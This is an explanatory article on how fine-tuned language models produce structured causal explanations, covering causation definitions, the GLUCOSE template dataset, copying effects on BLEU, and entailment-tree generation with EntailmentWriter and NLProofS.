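# Structured causal explanations from fine-tuned language models and their translation into symbolic form

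## What a structured causal explanation is

A structured causal explanation is a statement, in ordinary language, of why something happened, written by filling in a fixed template such as "A causes B". The template allows a computer program to find the parts that were filled in, turn them into symbols, and then reason with the result or check it. Since about 2020, researchers have trained language models to write such explanations, at first about events in short everyday stories and more recently about the behaviour of language models.

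In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of textual explanations and found three main types. Highlights mark the words of a text that support an answer. Free-text explanations are ordinary prose. Structured explanations are "not entirely free-form although they are still written in natural language". They note that structured explanations have no common definition and that every dataset has its own format. Some formats chain whole facts together, while others limit the phrases and connecting words that a writer may use.

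### Language models and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), an example model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats with the longer text.

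Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most tokens in English are whole words. Words in other languages are split into smaller pieces, and a 12-word German title in the same textbook is 27 tokens long. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in and produce at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the documentation page for a model released in September, lists a window of one million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000.

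Training starts with pretraining, which Jurafsky and Martin compare to a guessing game. The model goes through billions of tokens of running text, predicting each token from the ones before it. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network, 405 billion of them in the largest Llama 3.1 model) to make the correct token a little more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the token that comes next.

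Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on examples of one task. Here an example is a pair: an input *x*, such as a story with a question about it, and an explanation *y* in the desired format. Training lowers this quantity, the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The explanation has *n* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. For each one, *p* is the probability that the model gave to that token after the input and the earlier tokens of the explanation. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, 0.5 adds about 0.7 (with natural logarithms), and 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. During training the earlier tokens always come from the example, never from the model's own predictions, a practice that Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. The sum runs over *y* and leaves out the input *x*. The publisher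 Manning, in a book chapter on instruction fine-tuning, calls this prompt masking, which is done so that the model learns to write responses rather than more questions.

The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole explanation, so a low loss means that the model would be likely to write exactly this explanation after this input. The loss doesn't measure whether the explanation is true. If the examples contain false explanations, the loss falls as the model learns to repeat them. If the model shifts probability from the example's wording to a true paraphrase, the loss rises. The choice between "causes" and "prevents" is one token among a dozen or so, and it gets no extra weight even though it reverses the meaning. For the model to learn to write true explanations, the examples must therefore be true, and someone has to decide what makes a causal statement true.

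### What makes "A causes B" true

A common view in science and statistics is that A is a cause of B if changing A would change B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* traces this idea through philosophy, econometrics and computer science. The change to A must be an intervention, which the entry describes as "surgical", meaning that any change in B must come through A.

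The barometer is the easy case. A low reading often comes before a storm, because falling air pressure produces both. Someone who sees the needle drop does well to expect rain. Someone who pushes the needle down with a finger has no effect on the weather. The notation for this, due largely to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, writes "do" for an intervention:

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{needle low}) \neq P(\text{storm}), \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{needle low})) = P(\text{storm})$$

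So the needle is not a cause of the storm. This conclusion depends on the intervention being surgical. If an experimenter looked up the air pressure every morning and set the needle to match, needle and storms would still go together, even though a free human choice fixed every reading. Similarly, giving patients a drug with no effect of its own can help them recover because they expect to, but the drug itself doesn't cause the recovery.

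(Critics have long complained that the definition is circular, since to change something is already to cause something. The encyclopedia entry accepts that the definition cannot reduce causation to anything non-causal. It argues that the circle is harmless so long as testing whether A causes B requires only knowledge of *other* causal relations.)

The hard case is an event with two causes, each sufficient alone. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the example of a forest fire. Lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a lit match, and either would have burned the forest down. The variables *L*, *M* and *F* stand for the lightning, the match and the fire, and each is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Then *F* = max(*L*, *M*), and in this case both *L* and *M* are 1. Changing either one to 0 leaves *F* at 1, so the simple test wrongly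 implies that the fire has no cause.

Halpern compares three repairs. Two older definitions, from joint work with Pearl, let the tester imagine that the match had not been dropped. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the match. Halpern's stricter, modified definition lets the tester hold other facts fixed as they actually were, but not imagine them otherwise. Now only a change to both *L* and *M* prevents the fire, so the cause is the pair, and the lightning is only part of a cause. One advantage is that this distinguishes the case from a fire that needed both, *F* = min(*L*, *M*), where the lightning and the match each pass the simple test separately. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and argues only that this one is useful. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness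 Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) builds on the modified definition.

A cause is also not always an explanation. *Causes and Explanations*, by Halpern and Pearl, gives the example of two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest. If one match is enough to start the fire, each arsonist alone explains it. If the fire needs both matches, each arsonist is still a cause, but neither alone is an explanation, given reasonable assumptions about what the person asking already knows.

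The choice of definition affects template design. "Lightning causes the fire" is true under the older definitions but incomplete under the modified one, and a template with room for only one cause can't express a pair of events as the cause. Most everyday explanations don't raise this problem. Halpern proves that when a single event passes the simple test, all three definitions call it a cause. But a program can't reliably interpret "A causes B" without a record of which convention the writer followed.

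### One event in three forms

Suppose that Tomas leaves the freezer door open one evening and the ice cream melts overnight. Here is the explanation as a free sentence, as a restricted template sentence, and as a logical rule:

```
Free text:  The ice cream was soup by morning because Tomas
            hadn't shut the freezer properly.

Template:   Tomas | leaves open | the freezer
            CAUSES  the ice cream | melts

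Rule:       leaves_open(P, F) ∧ freezer(F) ∧ inside(X, F) ∧ frozen(X)
            → melts(X)
```

The free sentence is the best of the three for a person. It gives the timing and hints at carelessness, and nobody takes "soup" literally. It is harder for a program to use, because the effect comes before the cause and the program has to infer that "soup" means melted and "hadn't shut properly" means open. Even the word "because" doesn't reliably mark the cause. In "Tomas must have left the freezer open, because the ice cream is soup", it introduces the evidence, so a program that read what follows as the cause would reverse cause and effect.

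The template sentence is stiff and leaves out the night and most of the blame, but anyone can still read it. Its slots (the places for subject, verb and object) let a program find the cause on the left of CAUSES and the effect on the right without understanding any of the words. The slots still contain English, so "leaves open" and "fails to close" are different strings, and nothing in the format connects them. *GLUCOSE* (Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues, 2020) places its own template rules "between free text and logical forms", and the template sentence belongs roughly there too.

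The rule replaces Tomas, the freezer and the ice cream with variables *P*, *F* and *X*, so it covers any person, any freezer and anything frozen inside (∧ means "and"). Both sentences are specific statements about one evening, while the rule is general. Halpern draws the same distinction between "David's smoking caused his cancer" and "smoking causes cancer". Whoever wrote the rule had to spell out what both sentences left to common sense, that the ice cream was in the freezer and was frozen. But the rule is false because it doesn't specify how long the door must stay open, so the ice cream melts even if a person opens it for five seconds. The two sentences are true because a human reader assumes the door was open for long enough, which a program applying the rule wouldn't do.

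The rule also loses its causal meaning, because the arrow means "if … then" rather than "causes". "If the barometer needle falls, a storm follows" has the same form and predicts reasonably well, though the needle doesn't cause the storm. The rule becomes causal only when the program treats it like the forest-fire equation, deliberately changing a value on the left and recomputing the right.

In return, the program can do things with the rule that it could not do with the free sentence. It can test the rule. If there were frozen peas in the same freezer, the rule implies that they thawed too, and someone can check. It can combine the rule with another, such as that melted things in cardboard leak, to explain the puddle on the floor. It can also reject a bad explanation before anyone reads it, such as one in which the ice cream leaves Tomas open, or one that contradicts a door sensor that recorded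 the freezer as shut. The approach is appealing because the program gains these abilities while the reader still gets a sentence. But the approach depends on the sentence and the rule making the same claim, and the missing "for long enough" shows how easily their meanings can differ.

### Explaining an event and explaining a model

The freezer example explains an event in the world, but an explanation can also be about a language model's behaviour. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation in the Era of Large Language Models*, use this difference as one way of sorting explanations. The two kinds can be worded alike, but checking whether they are true requires different methods.

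Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, give an example in which the explanation is about a language model. This model, called the target model, answers a quiz question whose input contains the words "Hint: B". A second model, the explainer model, which can start out as a copy of the target, has to state whether the target's answer would change without the hint and, if so, what the new answer would be. To get the correct explanation, the researchers intervene by deleting the hint and running the target model again. The outcome becomes the *y* in the fine-tuning loss. The loss still doesn't check whether *y* is true, but *y* now comes from a measurement rather than someone's opinion.

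Nobody can do this for the freezer. That night happened once, with the door open. A second tub in a second freezer would test the general rule, but not the claim about Tomas, since there might also have been a power cut. In practice a checker compares an explanation of an event with human judgement, with a reference explanation or with other known facts. With a model, the researcher can restore the exact input, change one thing, and repeat this as often as the budget allows. (If the model picks its words at random, a single run proves little, and the researcher has to compare how often each answer comes up.)

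A model that writes "Tomas left the freezer open, so the ice cream melted" has explained why the ice cream melted, but not why it wrote that sentence. The sentence may be true even if a hint in the input led the model to write it, and checking the freezer would not reveal the hint. For explanations of models, Zhu and colleagues therefore list plausibility (how convincing the explanation is to its audience) separately from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what led to the model's output).

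Rerunning the model doesn't solve the problem in the forest fire example, either. If the input contains two hints that both point to B, the model may still answer B when either one is deleted alone. Someone who read two correct explanations, one for each deletion, would learn that neither hint made a difference and conclude that the model had worked out the answer unaided. Woydt and colleagues point out that explanations built on single what-if changes generally miss causes that back each other up. Hints could be deleted in combination, but 20 removable pieces of input already allow more than a million combinations. Woydt and colleagues propose a method that finds every actual cause in a system whose equations are already known. The computation it needs still grows exponentially in the worst case, and their experiments show that the method is practical for systems of up to 15 variables.

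## Causal rules in a fixed sentence template

GLUCOSE is a set of about 335,000 explanations of events in short children's stories. Each explanation pairs a specific statement about the story with a general rule that should hold in other stories. Elemental Cognition, the company that built it, argues that language models learn from documents, which tend to leave out the obvious. People rarely write that falling down leads to being on the ground, so the company paid crowd workers to write such things down.

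### The template

Every explanation consists of a cause (the antecedent), a connective and an effect (the consequent), in that order. The connective is one of a few fixed phrases, such as "Causes/Enables". Workers fill in slots for subject, verb, objects and prepositions, and a program joins their entries into a sentence.

In the main example that Mostafazadeh and colleagues give, Gage is out on his bike when a car turns in front of him. He turns sharply, falls off and skins his knee. The sentence to explain, called *X*, is the one in which he turns. Here is one explanation of it, split into slots:

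```
Specific statement
  antecedent   subject: A car        verb: turned
               preposition: in front of    object: him
  connective   Causes/Enables
  consequent   subject: Gage         verb: turned    object: his bike

General rule
  antecedent   subject: Something_A  verb: turns
               preposition: in front of
               object: Something_B (that is Someone_A's vehicle)
  connective   Causes/Enables
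  consequent   subject: Someone_A    verb: turns     object: Something_B
               preposition: away from      object: Something_A
```

The letters are indices that mark Something_B as the same thing on both sides of the rule, so a program doesn't have to work out what "him" or "it" refers to. The attribute phrase in parentheses limits what a variable can stand for. Here Something_B has to be somebody's vehicle. Something_A has no attribute phrase, so a butterfly that turns in front of a truck also satisfies the antecedent, and the rule then implies that the driver swerves to avoid it.

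A worker answers ten questions about each *X*, which the paper calls dimensions. Five concern what came before *X* and five mirror them for what came after:

| The other side of the rule is | Before *X* | After *X* |
|---|---|---|
| an event | 1 (Causes/Enables) | 6 (Causes/Enables) |
| an emotion or basic drive | 2 (Motivates) | 7 (Causes) |
| a location | 3 (Enables) | 8 (Results in) |
| a possession | 4 (Enables) | 9 (Results in) |
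| some other attribute | 5 (Enables) | 10 (Results in) |

For Gage, the entry for dimension 2 is that he wants to be safe, for dimension 3 that he was close to a car, and for dimension 4 that he has a bike. The entry for dimension 8 is that his turn leaves him further from the car. Dimensions 5, 7, 9 and 10 are empty.

The two event dimensions accept any words. The others have fixed lists for some slots. A possession takes only the verb "possess", and an emotion or drive takes only "feels", "wants" or "likes". A location takes a form of "to be" and one of a dozen or so prepositions. For emotions, the object slot also has a list, with entries such as curiosity, anger, disgust, safety and friendship, but workers could add to it.

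The format doesn't guarantee that workers use the slots as intended. In a sample entry from the documentation that Mostafazadeh and colleagues published with the data, a school's having a football team causes or enables a game last weekend, and the verb slot contains "was last weekend". The general rule replaces the school and the team with variables but keeps "The game was last weekend", so half of the rule is still about one particular game.

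### Who wrote the rules

Mostafazadeh and colleagues used 4,881 stories from ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence everyday stories that crowd workers had written earlier. They chose stories with vocabulary that suits children aged five to eight. To join, a worker had to score at least 90% on a ten-question test, which included spotting rules that were too narrow or too broad. The 371 people who took part earned an average of $1.60 for just under nine minutes' work. Three workers answered for each sentence, and an expert reviewed samples and rated the workers. The workers produced about 670,000 annotations, made up of 335,000 statements, each paired with its rule.

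The ratings depended mainly on the general rules. The specific statements were good on average regardless of who wrote them, but the weaker workers wrote general rules that were too specific or misused the attribute phrases.

Mostafazadeh and colleagues compared the GLUCOSE rules with two older collections of common sense. ConceptNet is a graph that links short phrases, and it mostly contains facts such as "an apple is a fruit". It has some causal links, but they can be baffling without context, as in "kill requires eat breakfast". ATOMIC has 877,000 if-then descriptions of what people intend, feel and do around about 24,000 events. Its entry for a person who arrives the next day lists going on vacation and attending a reunion as intentions, and relaxing and meeting friends as effects, but does not record which intention leads to which effect. GLUCOSE ties each rule to one story, which keeps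 each intention matched with its effect. It also covers events that involve no people.

The measured overlap was small. At most 1.2% of the rules about what causes or enables an event (dimension 1) had a match in ConceptNet and at most 7.8% in ATOMIC, and the rules about location and possession had no matches. The paper calls these figures a ceiling because the matching was lenient about verbs. But a match also had to share more than half its words with the rule, so an entry that expressed the same idea in different words would have been missed.

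GLUCOSE and ATOMIC also differ in content. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) converted part of GLUCOSE into descriptions of the world before and after each event. Of the changes, 55.8% were in the status of a person or thing, 20.2% in possession and 11.4% in emotion, whereas ATOMIC mainly covers mental and emotional states.

### Merging "causes" and "enables"

The design began with 18 dimensions. Pilot studies reduced them to the ten that workers could reliably tell apart. The distinction between causing and enabling an event, for example, was dropped because workers disagreed on it too often.

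Two explanations from the data show what is lost in the merger. In one, Fred wakes up late and misses his bus. In the other, Karen makes a pan of lasagna and brings it to a party. Both use "Causes/Enables", and both pass the test from the previous section, that changing the first event would change the second. If Fred had woken on time, he would have caught the bus, and if Karen hadn't made a lasagna, she would have had none to bring. Both are reasonable answers to "why did this happen?"

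The difference appears when a program uses the general rules to predict. Waking up late makes it fairly likely that someone misses something. The worker's rule for Karen is that someone who prepares a dish takes it to an event, and a program that applies it forwards would predict that every home-cooked dinner is taken to an event. Making the lasagna only made it possible to bring one. A program can't tell the two rules apart from what they contain. The merger applies to the event dimensions, which contain 34.5% of all the rules.

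The merged label is more reliable but less informative. Keeping the distinction may not have been better, since labels on which trained workers disagree are mostly noise. The merged label suits explanation after the fact, which was the task, better than prediction.

### The models and their scores

Mostafazadeh and colleagues tested models on 500 story sentences. Each model received a story, a marked sentence and a dimension number, and had to write the explanation. Three of the best workers rated each answer from 0 ("completely incorrect") to 3 ("completely correct").

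The first model was GPT-2, with 774 million parameters and no fine-tuning. It was given the story, the sentence and a word such as "because", and it continued the text. Where the template allowed only certain words, such as prepositions of place, the program restricted GPT-2 to those words, an early use of constrained decoding. Its average ratings ranged from 0.6 to 1.2, depending on the dimension.

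The researchers then fine-tuned the same GPT-2 in two ways. The first version wrote only the missing side of the specific statement and copied *X* for the other side. The second version wrote whole explanations, with separate models for statements and rules. They also fine-tuned T5, a model of almost the same size, to write the specific statement and the general rule together. T5 processes the entire input before it writes, whereas GPT-2's representation of each word depends only on the words before it. They trained the models on an early version of the data, with about 440,000 annotations.

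These are the average ratings over the ten dimensions, calculated from the published table:

| Who wrote the explanation | Specific statements | General rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, prompted | 0.84 | – |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned, one side only | 2.21 | – |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned, whole explanation | 1.97 | 1.74 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 2.60 | 2.30 |
| Human workers | 2.80 | 2.56 |

T5 performed nearly as well as the human workers, though the gap was statistically significant in most dimensions. The test set was also easier than the stories as a whole, because it included only cases that three top-rated workers had answered in nearly the same words. This excluded events that people explain in different ways.

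These scores show that in 2020 a model with under a billion parameters could do the task after fine-tuning but not from a prompt alone. They are now mainly of historical interest, since they are little evidence of what a current model needs.

General rules scored lower than specific statements for every writer in the table who attempted both. A specific statement requires the model to paraphrase a sentence and name one plausible cause or effect, while a rule also requires it to choose how far to generalize each part so that the result stays true outside the story. In Karen's story, nobody else wants the lasagna, and Karen eats it for a week. The fine-tuned GPT-2 produced a rule that cooking food causes or enables some people "to be turned away" because of it. T5's rule, that someone who makes food eats it, is mostly correct but uninteresting.

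The human workers lost 0.24 points between statements and rules, and T5 lost 0.30. So most of the drop seems to come from the task rather than from the model. T5's two lowest averages for rules were 1.9 and 1.7, well below people. The paper places its worst results in the two "other attribute" dimensions, which had the fewest training examples and the most varied content. (The published table and the online documentation list some of the per-dimension scores in a different order, but the averages agree.)

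### Copying and inference

One side of every explanation restates *X*, and the other side often restates another sentence of the story. Mostafazadeh and colleagues checked 100 samples from each of the two event dimensions. In 66% of the samples for causes and 63% for effects, at least one worker had added something that wasn't in the story. In the rest, all the workers had only joined paraphrases of the story's sentences. They argue that making the link explicit is itself the common-sense knowledge. That is a fair defense of the data, because "Fred woke up late" and "Fred missed his bus" don't state that one led to the other. But the overlap means that a model can produce much of a good answer by copying.

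The copied part of an explanation raises its automatic score, BLEU, which counts how many of a text's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in a reference text. If the reference is "Fred wakes up late Causes/Enables Fred misses his bus" and a model writes "catches" instead of "misses", the explanation is absurd but still scores 66 out of 100, counting "Causes/Enables" as one word. That is more than the 57 that the fine-tuned GPT-2 averaged for its specific statements.

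Mostafazadeh and colleagues defended BLEU by reporting that it correlated strongly with human ratings on their test set (a Spearman correlation of 0.891). They credit the template, which leaves fewer ways to word a correct answer. A study by Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, gives this some support. They had 20 models fill in missing sentences in free text, including ROCStories, and found that five automatic scores, most of them based on word overlap, correlated only weakly with judged quality. The task and the scores were different, and the judge was another language model, but the contrast is what one would expect if the template had made BLEU usable. Even so, a good correlation across whole systems doesn't make BLEU reliable for a single explanation, as the example of Fred's bus shows.

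Li, Martin and Callison-Burch (2022), in *CIS²*, tested how much of the score came from copying. They fine-tuned T5 several times to write the same explanations, each time with different sentences removed from the input. The BLEU scores for specific statements were:

| Input to T5 | BLEU |
|---|---|
| The whole story, with *X* marked | 70.7 |
| *X* and the sentences before it | 68.3 |
| The whole story except *X* | 41.6 |
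| Only the sentences before *X* | 35.9 |

In the last row, the model has to guess both the sentence it is explaining and the explanation, and it still gets half the full score. Li and colleagues doubt that this means it is half as good at inference. Adding *X* to that input brings the score almost back to its full value. They concede that a model without *X* has little to go on, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the model copies. Better evidence is that general rules scored lower than specific statements when *X* was in the input and higher when it wasn't, which fits a model that gains from copying a story's exact words when it can.

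An alternative to writing out the explanation is for the model to output only sentence numbers and a connective, for example that sentence 4 (the tools were stolen) causes or enables sentence 2 (the narrator can't find them). There are 100 possible outputs and no partial credit. A T5 model trained this way picked the right sentence 66.2% of the time. The T5 model that wrote full explanations did so 61.9% of the time, after a program matched its phrases to the nearest story sentences. Choosing at random would give 25%.

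The difference of 4.3 percentage points is modest, and it depends on how phrases are matched to story sentences. A program had also created the reference answers by finding the story sentence most similar to each worker's phrase. When Li and colleagues used BLEU instead of a neural similarity measure to do this, the order reversed: the model that wrote full explanations scored 66.0%, and the one trained on numbers scored 57.2%. They had a good reason to choose the neural measure, since BLEU measures overlap in wording, but people haven't checked the answers individually.

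T5 seems to have learned a good deal about causes even when it had to write phrases, though less than a BLEU score of 70 would suggest. The sentence-number format also loses the most valuable part of GLUCOSE, the causes that aren't stated in the story, because no sentence number is correct for them. Li and colleagues point to TellMeWhy, a set of 30,000 questions about why characters act as they do, on which models performed worst when the answer was outside the story.

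### Newer models on similar tasks

In *ACCESS*, Vo, Qu and colleagues (2025) grouped the events in GLUCOSE's general rules by meaning, so that needing money and needing cash count as one event. This produced 725 events and 1,494 causal links. They also wrote 480 multiple-choice questions about the causes and effects of events in the stories.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found at least one correct answer for 79.0% of the questions, and for 71.9% when the stories were paraphrased. By then, prompting alone could do much of what it had failed to do with GPT-2, though GPT-4o-mini only had to pick a sentence, which is easier than writing a rule. With the relevant links from ACCESS in the prompt, the figures rose to 89.4% and 91.2%. Some of this gain came from the overlap in sources, since the links and the correct answers both come from GLUCOSE.

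When Vo and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to generalize phrases from the stories, the results were still too general. "Amanda feels excited" and "He is scared" both became a person feeling an emotion, and "Tom works hard" became a person doing something. A rule with that last phrase as its antecedent would apply to everyone all the time.

Two other papers from 2025 locate the difficulty further from the obvious cases. *Com²* (2025) reports human-like performance on simple common sense and weaker results on questions such as an event's long-term effects, with improvement when models reason at length or receive further training. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) asked people and models open questions such as why there was a loud noise at the end of a story. Both were more likely to name an earlier event if the story described it as still going on than if it was finished.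 But the models named that event much less often than people did. One explanation the paper offers is that they lose track of causes from early in the story. (Both papers predate the models of 2026.)

### What a single rule cannot express

Workers can write negated events, such as someone who "cannot find" something, because the event dimensions have no word lists. The other dimensions have fixed lists, which contain no negated verbs. When a thief takes Ana's bike, the template can express that the thief now possesses it, but not that Ana no longer does. Locations are a little easier, because "outside of" and "far from" can partly substitute for "not in" and "not near". Even in the event dimensions, the template does not connect "cannot find" with "find". When Vo and colleagues sorted the phrases by meaning, they had to tell annotators to keep "do not eat", "cannot eat" and "should not eat"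 separate.

**Omissions.** Suppose Ana's neighbour promises to water her fern while she is away but forgets, and the fern dies. "The neighbour does not water the fern Causes/Enables the fern dies" fits the template. The general rule, that Someone_A doesn't water a plant and the plant dies, is far too broad. It also covers the mail carrier, who didn't water the fern either and would have saved it if he had. People blame the neighbour because she had promised, and an attribute phrase can express this: "Someone_A (who promised to water Something_A)". The template can therefore handle omissions if the writer notices that the phrase is needed. Nothing in the specific statement prompts her to add it, because everyone reading it knows about the promise.

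Almost every rule in GLUCOSE has exceptions. For example, cyclists sometimes brake instead of turning. The template has no slot for how often a rule holds or when it fails, so waking up late and missing a bus gets the same form as dropping a glass and having it fall. A 2026 survey, *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, lists estimating the strength of a causal link as a separate ability from finding and explaining the link.

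Vo and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much the rules depend on their stories. They asked three annotators whether, in everyday life, one event directly causes the other in 2,862 pairs linked in GLUCOSE. The annotators said yes to 39.6% of the pairs. This is a reason not to treat the rules as general laws outside their stories, but it isn't an error rate for GLUCOSE. Each event was a group of phrases, and a pair became a candidate if just one phrase in the first group caused one in the second. The annotators also first judged each pair without its story, under a stricter definition of causation that excluded intermediate steps.

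Two causes fit into one antecedent if they share a verb, as in "lightning and a match hit the forest". If they don't, a worker has to fit two events into one side of the rule or leave one out. Some workers combined them in phrases such as "take something and leave", and Vo and colleagues' annotators then had to decide which action was the main one.

GLUCOSE usually records an event's causes in separate rules. Gage turned his bike because a car came at him, because he wanted safety and because he had a bike to turn, and these causes appear under dimensions 1, 2 and 4. He wouldn't have turned if any one of these had been missing, but nothing marks the three as jointly necessary, and two workers' rival guesses about a single cause would look the same. The indices only connect the two sides of one rule, so Someone_A in the rule about wanting safety and Someone_A in the rule about having a bike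 need not be the same person. A program that combines the rules has to go back to the specific statements to find that both refer to Gage.

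## Explanations with several linked steps

GLUCOSE rules are hard to join because nothing in one rule refers to another. An entailment tree avoids this problem by giving every statement a label that later steps can refer to. The leaves at the bottom of the tree are known facts, the hypothesis at the top is the claim to be explained, and each statement in between follows from the statements directly below it.

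### Writing a tree as a line of text

A language model writes one token after another and can't draw branches. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, therefore wrote each tree as a list of steps. One of their examples has two:

```
sent2 & sent5 -> int1: Eruptions block sunlight; sent4 & int1 -> hypot
```

The labels sent1, sent2 and so on stand for the input sentences, and hypot stands for the hypothesis. The sign "&" means "and", "->" means "entails", and a semicolon separates the steps. The intermediate conclusion int1 is not in the input, so the model has to write it out once, after which it can use the label alone.

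To rebuild the tree, take the steps in order. The first puts int1 above sent2 and sent5. The second puts hypot above sent4 and int1. Nothing is above hypot, so it is the root. Sentences 1 and 3 appear in neither step, so the explanation doesn't use them. Suppose that sentence 2 is "Eruptions throw up ash", sentence 5 is "Ash blocks sunlight", sentence 4 is "Plants die without sunlight", and the hypothesis is "Eruptions can kill plants". Then the tree is:

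```
hypot: Eruptions can kill plants
├── sent4: Plants die without sunlight
└── int1: Eruptions block sunlight
    ├── sent2: Eruptions throw up ash
    └── sent5: Ash blocks sunlight
```

Every statement comes after the ones it depends on, so a program can build the tree in one pass through the line. But the same tree can have several correct lines. Here there are four, because swapping the two labels before either arrow leaves the tree unchanged. The fine-tuning loss rewards only the version in the training example.

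### EntailmentBank and EntailmentWriter

EntailmentBank, the dataset that Dalvi and colleagues built, has 1,840 trees that explain the answers to grade-school science questions. Three students wrote them in about 600 hours of paid work. Each step had to be a conclusion that "a person would typically infer", a looser standard than logical proof. Half of the trees have one or two steps, and the largest have 17.

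EntailmentWriter is the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, fine-tuned on 1,313 of these trees. It receives the question, the answer, the hypothesis and some sentences, and writes the tree as a line of text. In Task 1, the sentences are exactly the leaves of the reference tree. Task 2 adds 15 to 20 irrelevant sentences. Task 3 provides only a collection of about 12,000 sentences, too many to fit in T5's input, so a separate program first selects 25.

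A scoring program matches the model's tree to the reference tree and compares three things:

- **Leaves:** whether the tree uses the right input sentences.
- **Steps:** whether each conclusion has exactly the right statements below it.
- **Intermediate conclusions:** whether each new sentence is close enough in meaning to the reference, according to a trained similarity measure.

Each has an F1 score, which falls both when the model adds wrong elements and when it misses right ones. The stricter score is the percentage of trees in which every element of that kind is correct. A whole tree counts as correct only if it passes the strict test on all three. In this table of test results, the F1 score comes first and the strict score second:

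| Task | Leaves | Steps | Intermediate conclusions | Whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: only the right sentences | 99.0 / 89.4 | 51.5 / 38.2 | 71.2 / 38.5 | 35.3 |
| 2: with irrelevant sentences | 89.1 / 48.8 | 41.4 / 27.7 | 66.2 / 31.5 | 25.6 |
| 3: the full collection | 39.9 / 3.8 | 7.4 / 2.9 | 35.9 / 7.1 | 2.9 |

In Task 2 the model chose its leaves well, with an F1 of 89, but only a quarter of its trees were correct. One reason is that every step in a tree has to be right. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five are right only about a third of the time. In practice the errors aren't independent, because a wrong intermediate conclusion becomes a premise of the next step. A missing leaf also undermines the steps that depend on it. In a tree about why mosquitoes move towards carbon dioxide, the model left out the fact that they feed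 on animal blood, so the tree couldn't establish that animals are food for mosquitoes.

Of the 87 trees that EntailmentWriter got entirely right in Task 2, 69 had a single step. A one-step tree has no intermediate conclusion, so the model only has to pick the right sentences and link them to the hypothesis. Of the 253 questions whose reference tree had two or more steps, it got 18 right, or 7%, which is below its average for all questions. In *MORSE*, Fu and Frank (2023) tested whether models trained on short trees can produce longer ones. When the training trees had one or two steps and the test trees had three, EntailmentWriter's F1 for steps was 18, even without irrelevant sentences in the input. Their own model, designed for this test, scored 19.

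Some of the failures come from the scoring. If the reference tree draws its conclusion from three sentences at once and the model combines two of them first, the leaves score 100 and the steps score 0, though both trees are valid. When Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 Task 1 trees by hand, they accepted 58%, compared with about 35% for the automatic score.

A strict score for the whole tree is right in principle, because one bad step can reverse an explanation. When asked whether a person can see someone in a dark room, the model had the correct answer (no) and the correct leaves. But it combined the fact that one person is in the room with the fact that another is looking in, and concluded that the person looking in can see the one inside.

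### Checking each step

The model's input includes the hypothesis that the tree has to end with, so the model often writes whatever intermediate conclusion leads there. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) gives an example in which the hypothesis is that the next new moon will occur on June 30. From two premises that mention no date, EntailmentWriter generated the conclusion that the new moon would occur 28 days after June 2. Earlier researchers had tried hiding the hypothesis, but then models wrote valid steps that did not help prove it.

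Yang and colleagues' NLProofS system uses one model, the prover, to generate steps and another, the verifier, to check them. The prover is a T5 model with 737 million parameters, fine-tuned to add one step to an unfinished tree, and it receives the hypothesis as input. The verifier is a fine-tuned text classifier that scores a step's validity from 0 to 1 from only the step's premises and conclusion. Its valid training examples come from EntailmentBank. A program created the invalid ones by removing a premise, replacing a premise with an irrelevant sentence, or copying a premise as the conclusion.

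A step's score is the average of the verifier's rating and the probability that the prover gave to the step. Every leaf scores 1. A statement *u*, derived by step *s* from statements *v*₁ to *v*ₗ, scores

$$\text{score}(u) = \min\big(\text{score}(s), \text{score}(v_1), \dots, \text{score}(v_l)\big)$$

The tree's score is the score of its hypothesis, which equals the score of the weakest step. If the first step of the eruption tree scores 0.9 and the second 0.6, the tree scores 0.6, and only a better second step would raise that. The score isn't the probability that the whole tree is valid. A tree with ten steps that each score 0.9 also scores 0.9, but if each step independently had a 90% chance of being valid, all ten would be valid only about 35% of the time.

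The search begins with one complete tree, which the prover writes step by step. The program stores the tree's statements and steps in a graph. It then repeatedly picks part of the graph as an unfinished tree and has the prover propose several next steps. It discards malformed steps and scores the rest. A step enters the graph if it adds a new statement or gives an existing statement a higher score. When a round leaves the graph unchanged, the program extracts the best tree for the hypothesis.

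These are the Task 2 results for models of the same size, with the percentage of valid steps among 100 that Yang and colleagues checked by hand for each of three systems:

| System | Whole tree correct | Valid steps |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter, as published | 20.9 | 43 |
| One pass, rebuilt by Yang and colleagues | 27.1 | – |
| Step by step, no search | 31.8 | 65 |
| Step by step, with search (NLProofS) | 33.3 | 77 |

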